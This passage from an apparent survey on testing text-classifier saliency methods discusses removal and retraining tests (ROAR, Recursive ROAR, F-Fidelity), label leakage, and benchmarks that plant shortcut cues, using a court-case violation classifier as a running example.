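Suppose that deleting the highest-scoring fifth of the words in a case lowers the predicted probability of a violation from 0.90 to 0.55, and that the drop is smaller for 49 of 50 random sets of words. The prediction for this text then depends on something in that fifth, when tested by deletion. This supports the claim that removing the highlighted words changes the predicted probability, but the label stays the same because 0.55 is still above the 0.5 threshold.

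The result applies to the set as a whole. In a 1,000-word account, the set contains 200 words, and five of them might be responsible for the entire fall. Putting words back and rerunning the model can narrow it down, but the evidence then comes from the removals, and the gradient scores only helped choose which words to try first.

A small drop is harder to interpret. If deleting only "detained" lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.89, the heat-map may have been wrong about the word, or the account may also mention "custody", which may be enough by itself to keep the probability high. Deleting both words would reveal the second explanation, and so would a good sufficiency score for "detained" alone, provided that an empty text gets a much lower probability. If the empty text gets 0.88, we shouldn't expect any deletion to lower the probability much, because the classifier predicts a violation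 almost regardless of the facts.

The opposite pattern, high comprehensiveness with poor sufficiency, would appear if "detained" mattered only together with "unlawfully". It can also arise because a rationale of a few words is too unusual an input for the model, so it's worth testing the pair as well as each word by itself.

Trying a different way of removing the highlighted words helps show whether a poor result comes from the heat-map or from the removal method. If masking "detained" has no effect but replacing it with "questioned" lowers the probability to 0.60, the classifier distinguishes detention from questioning, and the mask token was a poor substitute for the absence of detention. A lawyer would normally care more about the replacement, because it produces an account that could have come before the court. But the replacement also changes the facts, so the rest of the account has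 to be consistent with it. For example, if the police only questioned the applicant, a later sentence should not describe the applicant as still in a cell.

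## Does retraining make the removal test fair?

A classifier trained on complete texts may react to the gaps that a removal test creates, so a drop in its accuracy doesn't prove that the missing words mattered. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) proposed ROAR ("remove and retrain"), which trains a new classifier on data with the same gaps. If the new classifier still does badly even after training on gaps, the missing parts presumably held information that the rest lacks.

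### How ROAR works

For text, the procedure has four steps:

1. Train a classifier and compute saliency scores for every text in the training and test sets.
2. In each text, replace the highest-scoring 10% of the words with a mask token.
3. Train a new classifier from scratch on the altered training texts and measure its accuracy on the altered test texts.
4. Repeat with larger fractions, and again with randomly chosen words.

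A saliency method does well if the new classifiers lose more accuracy when its top words are removed than when random words are. Hooker and colleagues replaced pixels in photographs with the average colour. They tested 18 ways of scoring pixels on three datasets and trained five networks for every setting, for a total of 2,700 training runs.

On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, a network trained on intact pictures classified 76.7% of intact pictures correctly. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels cut its accuracy to 0.5%, but new networks trained on pictures altered this way reached 63.5%. Most of the original network's drop therefore came from the unfamiliar look of the altered pictures, and only about 13 points came from lost information.

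The plain gradient and integrated gradients both did worse than random selection on all three datasets. VarGrad, which measures how much the gradient varies over 15 noisy copies of the picture, did far better. Hooker and colleagues also ran the reverse test, where the new networks see only the highest-scoring pixels. The table gives the percentage accuracy of new ImageNet networks that see a tenth of the pixels.

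| Ranking of pixels | Only the top tenth kept | Only the bottom tenth kept (ROAR at 90%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.6 | 63.5 |
| Edge detector | 65.8 | 65.9 |
| Gradient | 67.6 | 66.8 |
| Integrated gradients | 70.4 | 68.2 |
| VarGrad | 53.4 | 10.4 |

A good ranking should give a high figure in the first column and a low one in the second. VarGrad does very well in the second column, where the gradient is worse than chance, but in the first column the gradient beats chance and VarGrad is ten points below it. Hooker and colleagues gave the reverse test little weight because it separated the methods less clearly. But the gradient's top tenth and bottom tenth were both more useful to a new network than a random tenth, which is odd if the ranking is no better than a guess. Part of the reason is probably that a signed ranking puts strongly negative pixels at the very bottom, although they matter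 a lot to the model. When Hooker and colleagues squared the scores before ranking, the gradient and integrated gradients did slightly better than random.

### Two words that carry the same information

Suppose half the cases in a training set ended in a violation. The words "detained" and "custody" both occur in all of those cases and in none of the others, while "Tuesday" occurs at random. A classifier has learned the logit 4x₁ − 2, where x₁ is 1 if "detained" is present and 0 otherwise, so no other word affects its output.

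| Removed from every text | Accuracy of the original classifier | Accuracy of a retrained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| "detained" | 50% | 100% |
| "custody" | 100% | 100% |
| "Tuesday" | 100% | 100% |
| "detained" and "custody" | 50% | 50% |

A heat-map that highlights only "detained" shows exactly what this classifier relies on. In ROAR it scores no better than a heat-map that highlights only "Tuesday", because the new classifier learns to use "custody" when "detained" is removed. The ordinary removal test, without retraining, correctly scores the "detained" heat-map higher in this case.

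Hooker and colleagues knew of this limitation. They expected that removing different fractions of the features would reveal redundancy, because accuracy would drop sharply once the last copy of the information was removed. That worked on artificial data with 16 features, four of them informative, when they removed features in an order fixed in advance. However, a faithful heat-map of the classifier above scores both "custody" and "Tuesday" at zero, so it gives no reason to remove "custody" early.

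### Rescoring after each round

Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, address this with Recursive ROAR. They mask the top 10% of the words, train a new classifier, compute new scores from it, and mask another 10%, repeating until every word is masked. In the example, the first round masks "detained", so the second classifier has to use "custody". An accurate method now highlights "custody", the second round masks it, and accuracy falls to 50%. Hooker and colleagues had recommended recomputing scores in this way for very simple models that ignore some of their inputs, but thought it was unnecessary for deep networks and required too much computation at their scale.

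The study covered eight datasets and two models, a recurrent network with attention and RoBERTa, with five training runs each. To get one score per method, Madsen and colleagues plot accuracy (or a similar measure) against the fraction of words masked, once for random words and once for the words the method ranks highest. They divide the area between these two curves by the area between the random curve and the accuracy on fully masked texts. Suppose accuracy is 90%, 80% and 50% when none, half and all of the words are masked at random, and 90%, 60% and 50% when they are masked in the method's order. The two areas are 10 and 25, so the score is 40%. A score of zero means the method is no better than random, and 100% means that masking the first words already removes everything useful.

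| RoBERTa, result in per cent | Gradient norm | Gradient × input | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 25.4 | 16.9 | 35.1 |
| Film-review sentences | 26.1 | 18.6 | 32.9 |
| Sentence pairs | 50.7 | 41.0 | 56.7 |
| Hospital records, diabetes | 57.9 | 53.4 | 26.1 |
| Hospital records, anaemia | 18.2 | 8.8 | 12.5 |
| Artificial questions, one fact needed | 64.2 | 52.1 | 48.2 |
| Artificial questions, two facts needed | 57.8 | 48.1 | 42.0 |
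| Artificial questions, three facts needed | 34.0 | 22.4 | −27.9 |

Integrated gradients came first on three datasets and the gradient norm on five. (Madsen and colleagues take the norm over the slopes for all the words in the vocabulary instead of the numbers in the embedding.) Results also depended on the model. On sentence pairs, integrated gradients scored 56.7% for RoBERTa and −13.9% for the recurrent network. Madsen and colleagues conclude that no general recommendation is possible and that practitioners have to test the methods on their own task and model. They also doubt that integrated gradients are usually worth about 50 times the computation of a single gradient.

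Some of these differences are uncertain. The 95% interval for integrated gradients on the hardest artificial questions runs from −77% to −10%, and the intervals for the hospital records are also wide. Integrated gradients used zeros as the reference input throughout, and a different reference might have changed its ranking.

The hospital records are the closest in length to the facts of a court case, averaging over 2,000 words, although RoBERTa read only the first 512 tokens. On the diabetes records, which are repetitive, the gradient norm beat random words only in the recursive version, which uses rescoring. With the recurrent network, the norm scored 57.4% on the diabetes records but 1.0% on the anaemia records, so even two sets of hospital notes of similar length can give very different results.

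### Gaps that give away the answer

Both versions of ROAR can leak the label into the altered texts. Researchers normally compute the scores for the correct label, and a method may highlight a word only where it supports that label. For example, if "detained" occurs in 60 of 100 cases with a violation and 40 of 100 without, a classifier that uses only this word is right 60% of the time. If the scores highlight the word only in the violation cases, removal leaves it only in the 40 cases without a violation. A new classifier can then predict no violation where "detained" appears and a violation everywhere else. It is right in 140 of the 200 cases, so removing an informative word has raised the accuracy from 60% to 70%.

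Madsen and colleagues saw RoBERTa's performance rise slightly in this way on the hardest artificial questions, after they removed 60% of the words. They argue that leakage can make a method look worse than it is but never better. That seems right for removal, since leakage can only help the new classifier. A comparison between two methods can still be wrong if one leaks more than the other.

*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2025) points out that signed scores make the problem worse. If film reviews all mix praise and criticism, removing the words that support the correct label strips the praise from positive reviews and the criticism from negative ones. The original classifier then labels positive reviews negative and negative reviews positive, so its accuracy drops below chance. A new classifier trained on the stripped reviews learns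 that leftover criticism marks a positive review, and it does very well. The same accurate ranking therefore gets a very good result without retraining and a very bad one with it.

Cai and colleagues suggest ranking by absolute value or, preferably, keeping the top-scoring features instead of removing them. In one of their image examples, with 90% of the features gone, integrated gradients looked poor under ROAR. Keeping the top features gave an accuracy more than 20% higher, as it should if those features are useful, and removing features by absolute value gave an accuracy 6% below that of random removal. But keeping features also biases the test. If a method highlights "and" only in positive reviews, the word remains only in those reviews and becomes a perfect cue for the new classifier, so leakage makes the method look better than it is.

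The positions of the removed words can also reveal the label, even when the remaining words don't. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) separates the information in the pixel values from the information in the pattern of removed pixels. It hides the pattern by replacing each removed pixel with a noisy blend of its neighbours. According to *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024), this method depends on properties of images and doesn't carry over to other data. Any classifier can still detect a row of mask tokens in an account of a case.

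ROAR also gives better scores to blurry heat-maps. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) processed finished maps without using the model or the data. This cannot add information about the model, yet it often improved the maps' ROAR results. Neighbouring pixels tend to contain similar information, so removing a solid patch destroys more of it than removing scattered points. That may have helped VarGrad, which seemed to Hooker and colleagues to remove whole objects.

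### Training the model on random gaps

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, avoid retraining by teaching the classifier to handle missing words during fine-tuning. They leave half of each batch of texts intact. For each text in the other half, they pick a random percentage between 0% and 100% and mask that share of the words at random. This training doesn't use saliency scores, so the scores cannot leak the label. They then run an ordinary removal test on the finished model, recalculating the scores each time roughly another 10% of the words are removed.

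They tried this with two sizes of RoBERTa on 16 datasets. Average performance on intact texts did not fall, though training took about twice as many passes through the data and sometimes failed on two sets of artificial questions. On fully masked texts, normally fine-tuned models did worse than a program that always picks the most common label, while the new models matched it. Only the new training made masked texts consistently pass as familiar in a statistical test of the network's internal activations, and some fully masked texts still failed. Such a test can fail to find a difference but can't prove there is none. Still, few removal studies check at all whether masked texts are familiar to the model.

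The table compares the results on film-review sentences with those from Recursive ROAR, using the same relative area, in per cent.

| Score | Recursive ROAR | Model trained on random gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 26.1 | 40.4 |
| Gradient × input, absolute value | 18.6 | 23.5 |
| Gradient × input, signed | not tested | −12.2 |
| Integrated gradients, absolute value | 32.9 | 45.3 |
| Integrated gradients, signed | not tested | 105.6 |
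| Masking one word at a time, signed | not tested | 171.3 |

Figures above 100% are possible because removing words by signed score can push the model towards the wrong label, which is worse than leaving it with no information. Keeping the signs therefore helps integrated gradients considerably when the model stays fixed, but it doesn't help gradient × input, whose signed version did worse than random. Masking one word at a time did best by a wide margin, for the same reason that LIME did well in the ERASER benchmark.

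Madsen and colleagues claim that the new training makes the scores more faithful, but the evidence is weak because the two columns come from different models and only Recursive ROAR suffers from leakage. They did not run the newer test on normally fine-tuned models, since they consider its results invalid there. The choice of test can also change which method looks better. On the artificial questions that need two facts, the gradient norm scored 57.8% and integrated gradients 42.0% in Recursive ROAR, but with the new training the two were nearly equal, at 96.3% and 98.3%.

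*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to an existing classifier by fine-tuning a copy of it on randomly masked inputs and using that copy to test the scores. It also caps the number of words the test may remove at the largest number removed in fine-tuning. If the cap is 10% and the heat-map highlights 200 words of a 1,000-word account, the test removes at most 100 of those 200, chosen at random. The same copy can test every saliency method, whereas ROAR needs new models for each.

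Zheng and colleagues checked the removal tests by taking a reasonable set of heat-maps and replacing more and more of each with noise. A sound test should rank the noisier maps lower. For one saliency method on small photographs, ROAR ranked the maps almost exactly backwards when the top pixels were removed, with a rank correlation of 0.99 where −1 would be ideal. F-Fidelity reached −0.60. The text experiments with a recurrent network did not include ROAR, and on film-review sentences the ordinary removal test already put the maps in the right order overall, so the case for F-Fidelity rests mainly on images. Detecting added noise is also easy, and success at it doesn't establish that the original maps were right.

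### Information in the data, or use by the model

Defenders of ROAR can point out that it deals with the out-of-distribution problem directly. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls it one of the more defensible criteria for this reason, but notes that it takes so much computation that it has only been used in small experiments. Critics object that ROAR tests the wrong model, because the original classifier is not used again once the scores have determined which words to remove.

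Hooker and colleagues concede that they evaluate a different model, but argue that if accuracy drops more than it does with random removal, the removed inputs were very likely informative to the original model too. This is plausible when a model has learned most of the predictive patterns in its data. It fails for the models people want to audit, which may have missed the best evidence or learned to use only one of several cues. A program that ranked words by how well they predict the label in the training data, without looking at any model, would probably do very well in ROAR. Yet it would produce the same heat-map for a classifier that uses only "detained" as for one that uses only "custody". Cai and colleagues also distinguish between what a model has learned and what its data contains, and as a compromise they propose freezing the original network and retraining only its last layer on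 the altered inputs.

Recursive ROAR addresses the redundancy objection but moves further from the original model, because each round computes saliency scores from a newly retrained one. Madsen and colleagues accept that its results apply to a type of model on a task, and not necessarily to a particular trained copy.

If people use the model trained on random gaps, the tested model and the explained model are the same. Otherwise the difference can matter a lot. The classifier with the logit 4x₁ − 2 fails whenever a gap hides "detained" but leaves "custody" visible. Fine-tuning on random gaps penalises those errors and pushes the classifier towards using either word. It still classifies every intact text correctly, so its accuracy on them stays the same, but removing "detained" alone no longer affects it. If F-Fidelity uses this copy to judge a heat-map of the original classifier, a correct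 highlight on "detained" looks worthless, just as it does in ROAR.

Basu and Chakraborty raise the same objection to F-Fidelity. They say it shows whether an explanation would be faithful if the model could handle altered inputs, whereas an auditor needs to know about the model as deployed. But the deployed model reacts arbitrarily to text with words removed, so testing it unchanged brings that problem back. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar would avoid the choice by training the model on text with gaps from the start and deploying that version. This is sensible for a new classifier, but it doesn't help with one already in use or with heat-maps already published.

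| Design | Model that decides the result | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary removal | The original | Does this model's output change when these words are missing? |
| ROAR | New models trained on altered texts | Can a model still predict the label without these words? |
| Recursive ROAR | A series of new models, each scored afresh | Does this method tend to find what models of this type use on this task? |
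| Training on random gaps | The model itself, if it is the one in use | Does the output of a model used to gaps change when these words are missing? |
| F-Fidelity | A copy fine-tuned on random gaps | Would these words matter to a version of the model that is used to gaps? |

If a legal scholar wants to know whether judgments remain predictable without any mention of detention, retraining without those words is the right test, because the question is about the data. The scholar can choose the words from a dictionary instead of a heat-map. A lawyer who wants to know whether a court classifier used the word "detained" in one applicant's case has to test that classifier itself.

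## Do the scores find a cue that is known to decide the label?

Nobody knows in advance which words a court classifier uses, so its heat-maps can't be checked against a known answer. Researchers can create a known answer by planting a cue that determines the label in the texts they use to train a classifier. If the classifier demonstrably follows the cue, an accurate score should rank the cue first. Bastings and colleagues built a detailed test of this kind for developers who want to find shortcuts, which are cues that predict the label in the training data but are irrelevant to the task.

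### Planting the cue

They used three English datasets with two labels each: film-review sentences (SST-2, about 20 tokens per text), whole film reviews (IMDB, about ten times as long) and Wikipedia comments, 9% of which are toxic. They copied a sample of texts from each dataset, inserted made-up tokens at random places, and gave each copy the label that the cue prescribed. Adding these copies made each dataset 20% larger, so a sixth of the training texts contained the full cue. It took one of three forms:

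- Single token: "#0" means that the label is 0, and "#1" means that it is 1.
- Token in context: "#0" and "#1" determine the label only if another special token also occurs in the text.
- Ordered pair: both "#0" and "#1" occur, and whichever comes first determines the label.

For the two-token cues, they also put one of the special tokens into some ordinary texts without changing the label, so a special token by itself did not predict the label.

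They then trained a BERT model and an LSTM (a recurrent network that reads word by word) for each of the nine combinations of dataset and cue. On new texts that all contained the cue, every model was at least 99.7% accurate. Models of the same design trained without the cue scored 50%, or chance level, so nothing else in those texts revealed the label. Training with the planted cue lowered accuracy on ordinary texts by at most 0.6 percentage points, averaged over the three cues. Because the original words might still have helped where the cue happened to agree with the original label, Bastings and colleagues repeated the test with cues that always contradicted that label. The results were very similar.

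They judged the rankings by two measures, precision and mean rank. Precision is the share of the top-ranked tokens that belong to the cue, taking only the top token for a single-token cue and the top two for the others. If a two-token cue is "#0" and "#1", and the top two tokens are "#1" and "dreadful", the precision is 0.5. Mean rank is how far down the list one has to go, on average, to find the whole cue.

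### A different winner for each network

The table gives precision for the single token, the token in context and the ordered pair, in that order. All the scores come from the logit, and LIME used 3,000 altered copies of each text.

| Network and score | Film sentences | Whole film reviews | Wikipedia comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, gradient norm | 0.99 / 0.99 / 1.00 | 0.99 / 0.87 / 0.96 | 0.99 / 0.99 / 1.00 |
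| BERT, mean gradient | 0.41 / 0.44 / 0.42 | 0.41 / 0.38 / 0.41 | 0.41 / 0.45 / 0.44 |
| BERT, gradient × input | 0.29 / 0.58 / 0.31 | 0.59 / 0.35 / 0.50 | 0.41 / 0.43 / 0.47 |
| BERT, integrated gradients from zeros | 0.29 / 0.58 / 0.31 | 0.59 / 0.35 / 0.50 | 0.41 / 0.43 / 0.47 |
| BERT, integrated gradients from mask tokens | 0.71 / 0.58 / 0.71 | 0.99 / 0.62 / 0.61 | 0.69 / 0.50 / 0.47 |
| BERT, integrated gradients from padding | 0.79 / 0.27 / 0.14 | 0.28 / 0.47 / 0.27 | 0.36 / 0.46 / 0.18 |
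| BERT, LIME | 0.98 / 0.88 / 0.77 | 0.99 / 0.77 / 0.71 | 1.00 / 0.59 / 0.78 |
| LSTM, gradient norm | 0.95 / 0.50 / 0.51 | 1.00 / 0.50 / 0.52 | 0.37 / 0.54 / 0.56 |
| LSTM, gradient × input | 1.00 / 0.76 / 0.92 | 1.00 / 0.35 / 0.81 | 1.00 / 0.68 / 0.88 |
| LSTM, integrated gradients from zeros | 1.00 / 0.72 / 0.83 | 0.99 / 0.67 / 0.80 | 1.00 / 0.95 / 0.95 |
| Random order | 0.06 / 0.10 / 0.10 | 0.00 / 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.03 / 0.07 / 0.06 |

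For BERT, the gradient norm found the cue almost every time, and it beat methods that take hundreds of times as much computation. For the LSTM, it usually found only one token of a two-token cue. When the cue was an ordered pair of tokens in whole reviews, the other token was on average 50 words down the list. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's skip connections make its gradients less noisy.

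Gradient × input had the opposite pattern. In the LSTM, it always found the single marker, but its precision fell to 0.35 for the token-in-context cue in whole reviews. The mean rank for that cue was 212, compared with 161 for random order. So the score often put part of the cue near the bottom, where a signed ranking lists the words that count most strongly against the prediction. The same happened with BERT for single markers in film sentences, where the mean rank was 17, compared with about 11 for random order. Ranking by absolute value would move such tokens up, perhaps to the top, but Bastings and colleagues did not include such a ranking.

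The results for integrated gradients on BERT depended heavily on the reference input. For single markers in whole reviews, precision was 0.99 with mask tokens as the reference and 0.28 with padding. Computing the scores from the probability instead of the logit lowered the mask-token results, from 0.69 to 0.28 or less for single markers in Wikipedia comments. Increasing the number of steps from 100 to 1,000 made little difference. A reference of zeros gave the same precision as gradient × input in all nine settings, to two decimals. This is surprising because integrated gradients is supposed to correct the single gradient by averaging many, and Bastings and colleagues do not explain it.

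The mean gradient probably performs poorly because of BERT's design. Before its first layer, BERT normalises each word's vector, which includes subtracting the average of its numbers. Raising all the numbers by the same amount therefore does not change the output. The mean gradient measures the effect of this change, so in exact arithmetic it would be zero for every word, and the published scores may be little more than rounding errors. This would explain why the logit and probability versions differ in precision by up to 0.04, although they should rank words identically in a two-class model. Rounding errors also tend to be largest where the slopes are largest, which may be why the mean gradient still did better than random order. In a similar test by Pezeshkpour and colleagues, gradient methods found single markers in film sentences only 12–13% of the time, which Bastings and colleagues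 attribute to averaging.

### Disagreement between rankings

These results help interpret the film review in which the gradient norm ranks "eastwood" highest, gradient × input and LIME rank it lowest, and integrated gradients place it in the middle. Bastings and colleagues note that a developer who suspects the model of linking certain names to a label couldn't tell whether this example supports the suspicion. But the highest and lowest rankings may be compatible, since "eastwood" could influence the output strongly while counting against the predicted label. Replacing the name would show whether it does. For this BERT model, the results with planted cues are some reason to take the high gradient norm seriously and very little reason to trust the middling score from integrated gradients.

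Other researchers have measured disagreement over whole rankings, often with Kendall's τ. This is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so it is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022) found low correlations between explanation methods, especially for a transformer, the type of network BERT is. In two of its example texts, τ averaged 0.01 and 0.05 across all pairs of methods. *Order in the Court* (2021) describes how researchers came to judge attention weights by their agreement with scores such as gradient × input. It extends these comparisons to a transformer and newer methods, and concludes that the methods tend to disagree.

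However, two methods can have a low τ and still agree on the words that matter. Suppose one word in a 200-word review decides the label, and two methods both rank it first but put the other 199 in unrelated orders. Only 199 of the 19,900 word pairs include the deciding word, so τ is about 0.01. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* argues against using rank correlation with existing methods to evaluate attention. A high τ would also prove little, since two methods can share a fault. A planted cue gives a better comparison because it shows which ranking is right about at least one or two words.

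### What perfect precision leaves open

Each figure in the table comes from one training run, so a difference as small as 0.58 versus 0.50 might disappear in another. The near-perfect results for BERT's gradient norm are still fairly convincing because they recur in nine separately trained models.

The cues were also unusually strong. "#0" has no meaning outside the experiment, its rule has no exceptions, and it overrides the rest of the text. In a court case, "detained" is at best one of many words that each shift the probability slightly, and this test doesn't show that the gradient norm would rank such words correctly. Court cases can also be far longer than film reviews, and precision mostly fell as texts got longer.

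A more basic problem is that the measures cover only models that use the markers. A program that highlights any string missing from an English dictionary would get a precision of 1.00 without using any information about the model. To rule this out, one would also have to give marked texts to a model that ignores the markers and check that the markers get low scores.

A saliency ranking can put the right tokens first and still not show how they determine the label. With the ordered pair, "#0" before "#1" gives one label and "#1" before "#0" gives the other, but an ideal heat-map colours the same two tokens in both cases. A reader might conclude that both tokens support the label, or that either would be enough. They would have to swap the tokens and run the model again to discover that order matters. Bastings and colleagues therefore recommend the L2 norm with BERT only when the question is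 whether a simple combination of tokens could determine the label.

### Star ratings and actors' names

At least 12% of the IMDB film reviews include a rating such as "3 out of 10", a natural cue that comes close to the planted ones. Other researchers have found that BERT classifiers learn to largely ignore the rest of such a review. *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience* tested whether pooling gradient-norm scores from many texts would reveal this reliance on ratings. It took the five highest-scoring tokens from each of 2,500 reviews that BERT had labelled negative, then sorted the reviews into five groups with similar top tokens.

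In one group, the top tokens were "10", "4", "3", "/" and "2". In this group, 98% of the reviews contained a rating, and the group included half of the 245 reviews with ratings in the sample. When reviews were grouped by how strongly each word is associated with the predicted label, instead of by saliency, only 12% of the reviews in the best group contained a rating. This is because "3" appears in both good and bad reviews, so it has little association with either label. Integrated gradients also did poorly.

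Most of the missing ratings were in reviews with at most one digit among the top five tokens. In those reviews, either the model relied on the rating and the gradient norm failed to show it, or the model relied on other words. Deleting the ratings and rerunning the model would show which explanation is right. Without that test, the 50% doesn't measure how many cases of reliance the scores missed. When a two-token cue was planted in film sentences, the model relied on it in every marked text, and the same procedure put all 227 of those texts into one group with no others.

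Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, planted a weaker cue made of ordinary words. They edited film reviews so that one actor's name appeared only in positive training reviews and another's only in negative ones, with such names in 0.3% of the training set. They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to classify the reviews. Accuracy on positive reviews fell from 84% with the original names to 54% with the "negative" actor. On negative reviews, it fell from 70% to 33% with the "positive" actor. The model used the names heavily, but unlike the models with planted markers, it also used the rest of the text. When 1% of the training set contained the cue, the misleading name caused an error in every review.

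Their detection test includes the control that the marker test lacks. They took 1,000 positive reviews and scored each one twice, once with the "negative" actor and once with a random name in the same place. A useful method should give the "negative" actor's name clearly higher scores, ignoring the sign. Integrated gradients separated the two sets of scores less well than LIME and the paper's own method, which traces label information from the network's attention heads back to individual words. Eshuijs and colleagues developed that method after studying how these same models process the names, so its advantage may not carry over to other cues. They didn't test the gradient norm, so its success on BERT remains unconfirmed for GPT-2 and for cues this weak.

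### Cues that grammar supplies

Grammar can provide a known cue without anyone editing the training data. Ding and Koehn studied language models that predict the next word. After "U.S. companies wanting to expand in Europe", the plural "companies" requires "are", but the singular "U.S." and "Europe" might mislead a model into choosing "is". If the model predicts a plural verb, the saliency scores pass the test only if the highest-scoring noun is plural. If the model wrongly predicts a singular verb, the highest-scoring noun must be singular.

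They also tested gender, using sentences where "she" or "he" could refer to different people. The choice of a verb depends on its meaning as well as its number, so they replaced each model's last layer with one trained to predict only number (singular or plural) or only gender (feminine or masculine). The table gives the percentage of cases that passed. The results for gradient × input, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients all use the product of gradient and embedding.

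| Network and score | Number, natural sentences | Number, artificial sentences | Gender, natural documents | Gender, artificial sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, gradient norm | 68 | 64 | 46 | 68 |
| LSTM, gradient × input | 45 | 30 | 29 | 40 |
| LSTM, SmoothGrad | 78 | 95 | 80 | 98 |
| LSTM, integrated gradients | 82 | 89 | 59 | 88 |
| Transformer, gradient norm | 60 | 67 | 51 | 48 |
| Transformer, gradient × input | 55 | 72 | 67 | 78 |
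| Transformer, SmoothGrad | 84 | 90 | 96 | 99 |
| Transformer, integrated gradients | 73 | 85 | 83 | 81 |

The gradient norm worked very well with BERT and planted markers but is unimpressive in the agreement test. Ding and Koehn left it out of their main comparison because it cannot give a misleading noun a negative score. This need not contradict Bastings and colleagues' findings. Their cue always determined the predicted label, so a method could succeed by measuring the strength of an influence without its direction. In the agreement test, some nouns support the prediction and others oppose it, as is also normal for the facts of a court case. A lawyer therefore can't use a norm to find out which facts counted in the applicant's favour.

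Ding and Koehn's answer key is less certain than a planted cue because they assume that the model follows grammar. In one example, a compressed version of their Transformer was given "The fact that this happened two years ago and there was a recovery" and correctly predicted a singular verb. All three of their main methods gave the highest score to a singular noun that isn't the subject, which must be "recovery". The test counts this as a pass because the noun is singular. The model may have used the wrong noun to get the right answer, in which case the scores would be accurate, but the test doesn't check this. Ding and Koehn accordingly call it a test of plausibility.

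Ding and Koehn added two checks of consistency. One swaps nouns where the change shouldn't matter, such as "nun" and "son" for "woman" and "boy". The other compares a model's scores with those of a smaller network trained to imitate it. For the LSTM, SmoothGrad passed 98% of the artificial gender cases, but its scores had a correlation of only 0.07 to 0.14 with those from the smaller network. As with two training runs of one model, this doesn't prove either set of scores wrong, but it does show that a good result for one network is weak evidence about closely related ones. Ding and Koehn recommend testing the methods on the exact model being interpreted.

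### Shortcuts nobody suspects

In all these tests, the researchers knew which tokens to look for, but an auditor who receives a finished classifier usually doesn't. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this situation with images in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in one class of hand X-rays, knee X-rays or dog photographs. They counted a model as relying on the cue if adding it to pictures from other classes changed the prediction to the cue's class more than 85% of the time. For the normal control models, the figure was below 10%.

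They used the structural similarity index to compare each heat-map with an ideal one that marks only the cue. For hand X-rays with a tag, the gradient maps scored 0.65 when the model relied on the tag and 0.56 when it did not. For dog photographs, the scores were 0.71 and 0.76, so the maps matched the ideal slightly better when the model ignored the tag. Integrated gradients scored 0.79 and 0.77 on the same photographs. A highlighted tag is therefore poor evidence that the model uses it. Tags are conspicuous, as "#0" is in a film review, which makes the missing control in the text experiments more worrying. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

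Adebayo and colleagues then used pictures without the cue, to imitate an auditor who doesn't suspect it. They compared the maps from a model that relied on the tag with the maps from a normal model. The similarity for the plain gradient was only 0.32 to 0.42, which is weak on their scale, so the maps did differ. They still conclude that the methods don't reveal an unknown shortcut. This seems right for practical purposes, because a difference between two maps doesn't show what caused it, and ordinary retraining changes maps too. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanation methods may be effective for unknown shortcuts. But it also compares models that have a shortcut with models that don't, and an auditor rarely has a clean model.

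Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. When the classifier relied on a planted cue and participants had not been warned about possible cues, the median rating was 4 with no explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad maps. The maps made people somewhat more cautious, but not enough to reject the model. Among other participants who had been warned, the median with SmoothGrad was still 3. Only a method that tests for concepts named in advance lowered the median to 2.

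They advise starting from a suspected cue, choosing inputs that contain it, and computing the scores for the class it is supposed to indicate. For text, one could gather cases that mention a particular police force and check the name's score for "violation". *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (2026) goes further and uses attribution scores to choose which words to alter in texts whose meaning should stay the same. The resulting errors showed that the models relied too heavily on named entities and topical keywords.

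Some shortcuts can't appear on a heat-map because the cue is missing from the input. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) trained a network that learned to recognise sheep by an artificial patch. A saliency map of a misclassified picture without the patch could not show the problem, so the paper traced it through the training data instead. The same could happen with a court classifier. Suppose it has learned to predict a violation when the facts include the word "represented", as in "represented by a lawyer", and it predicts no violation in a case without that word. The heat-map can colour only the words in the text, so a reader would look for the reason among them and miss the effect of the absent word.

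In other shortcuts, the cue is a relation between words. *UNMASK* (2026) examined models that judge whether one sentence follows from another and found that they rely heavily on how many words the two sentences share. In its tests, word overlap changed the predicted probability by 11 to 15 percentage points. A heat-map of such a pair might colour "doctor" in both sentences, and the reader would probably conclude that the model relies on the word itself rather than on the overlap.

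## What changes when the classifier is a large language model?

A large language model can classify a case without training for the task. The user puts the facts into a prompt, asks whether the court found a violation, and reads the model's written answer. At each step, the model computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary, rather than for classes such as "violation", then picks a token, adds it to the text, and repeats. To get a saliency score, one first has to choose which of these logits to differentiate.

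### Choosing the output to explain

If the prompt demands a one-word answer, the obvious choice is the label word. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, score the label word for film reviews, after a prompt that tells the model to respond only with "Positive" or "Negative". But a single label word's logit can be misleading, as it can in an ordinary classifier with several classes. Suppose that parts of a prompt about a court case add the following amounts to two logits, in a model that simply sums them:

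| Part of the prompt | Logit of "yes" | Logit of "no" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Answer yes or no" | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| "detained" | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| "released" | 1 | 2 | −1 |
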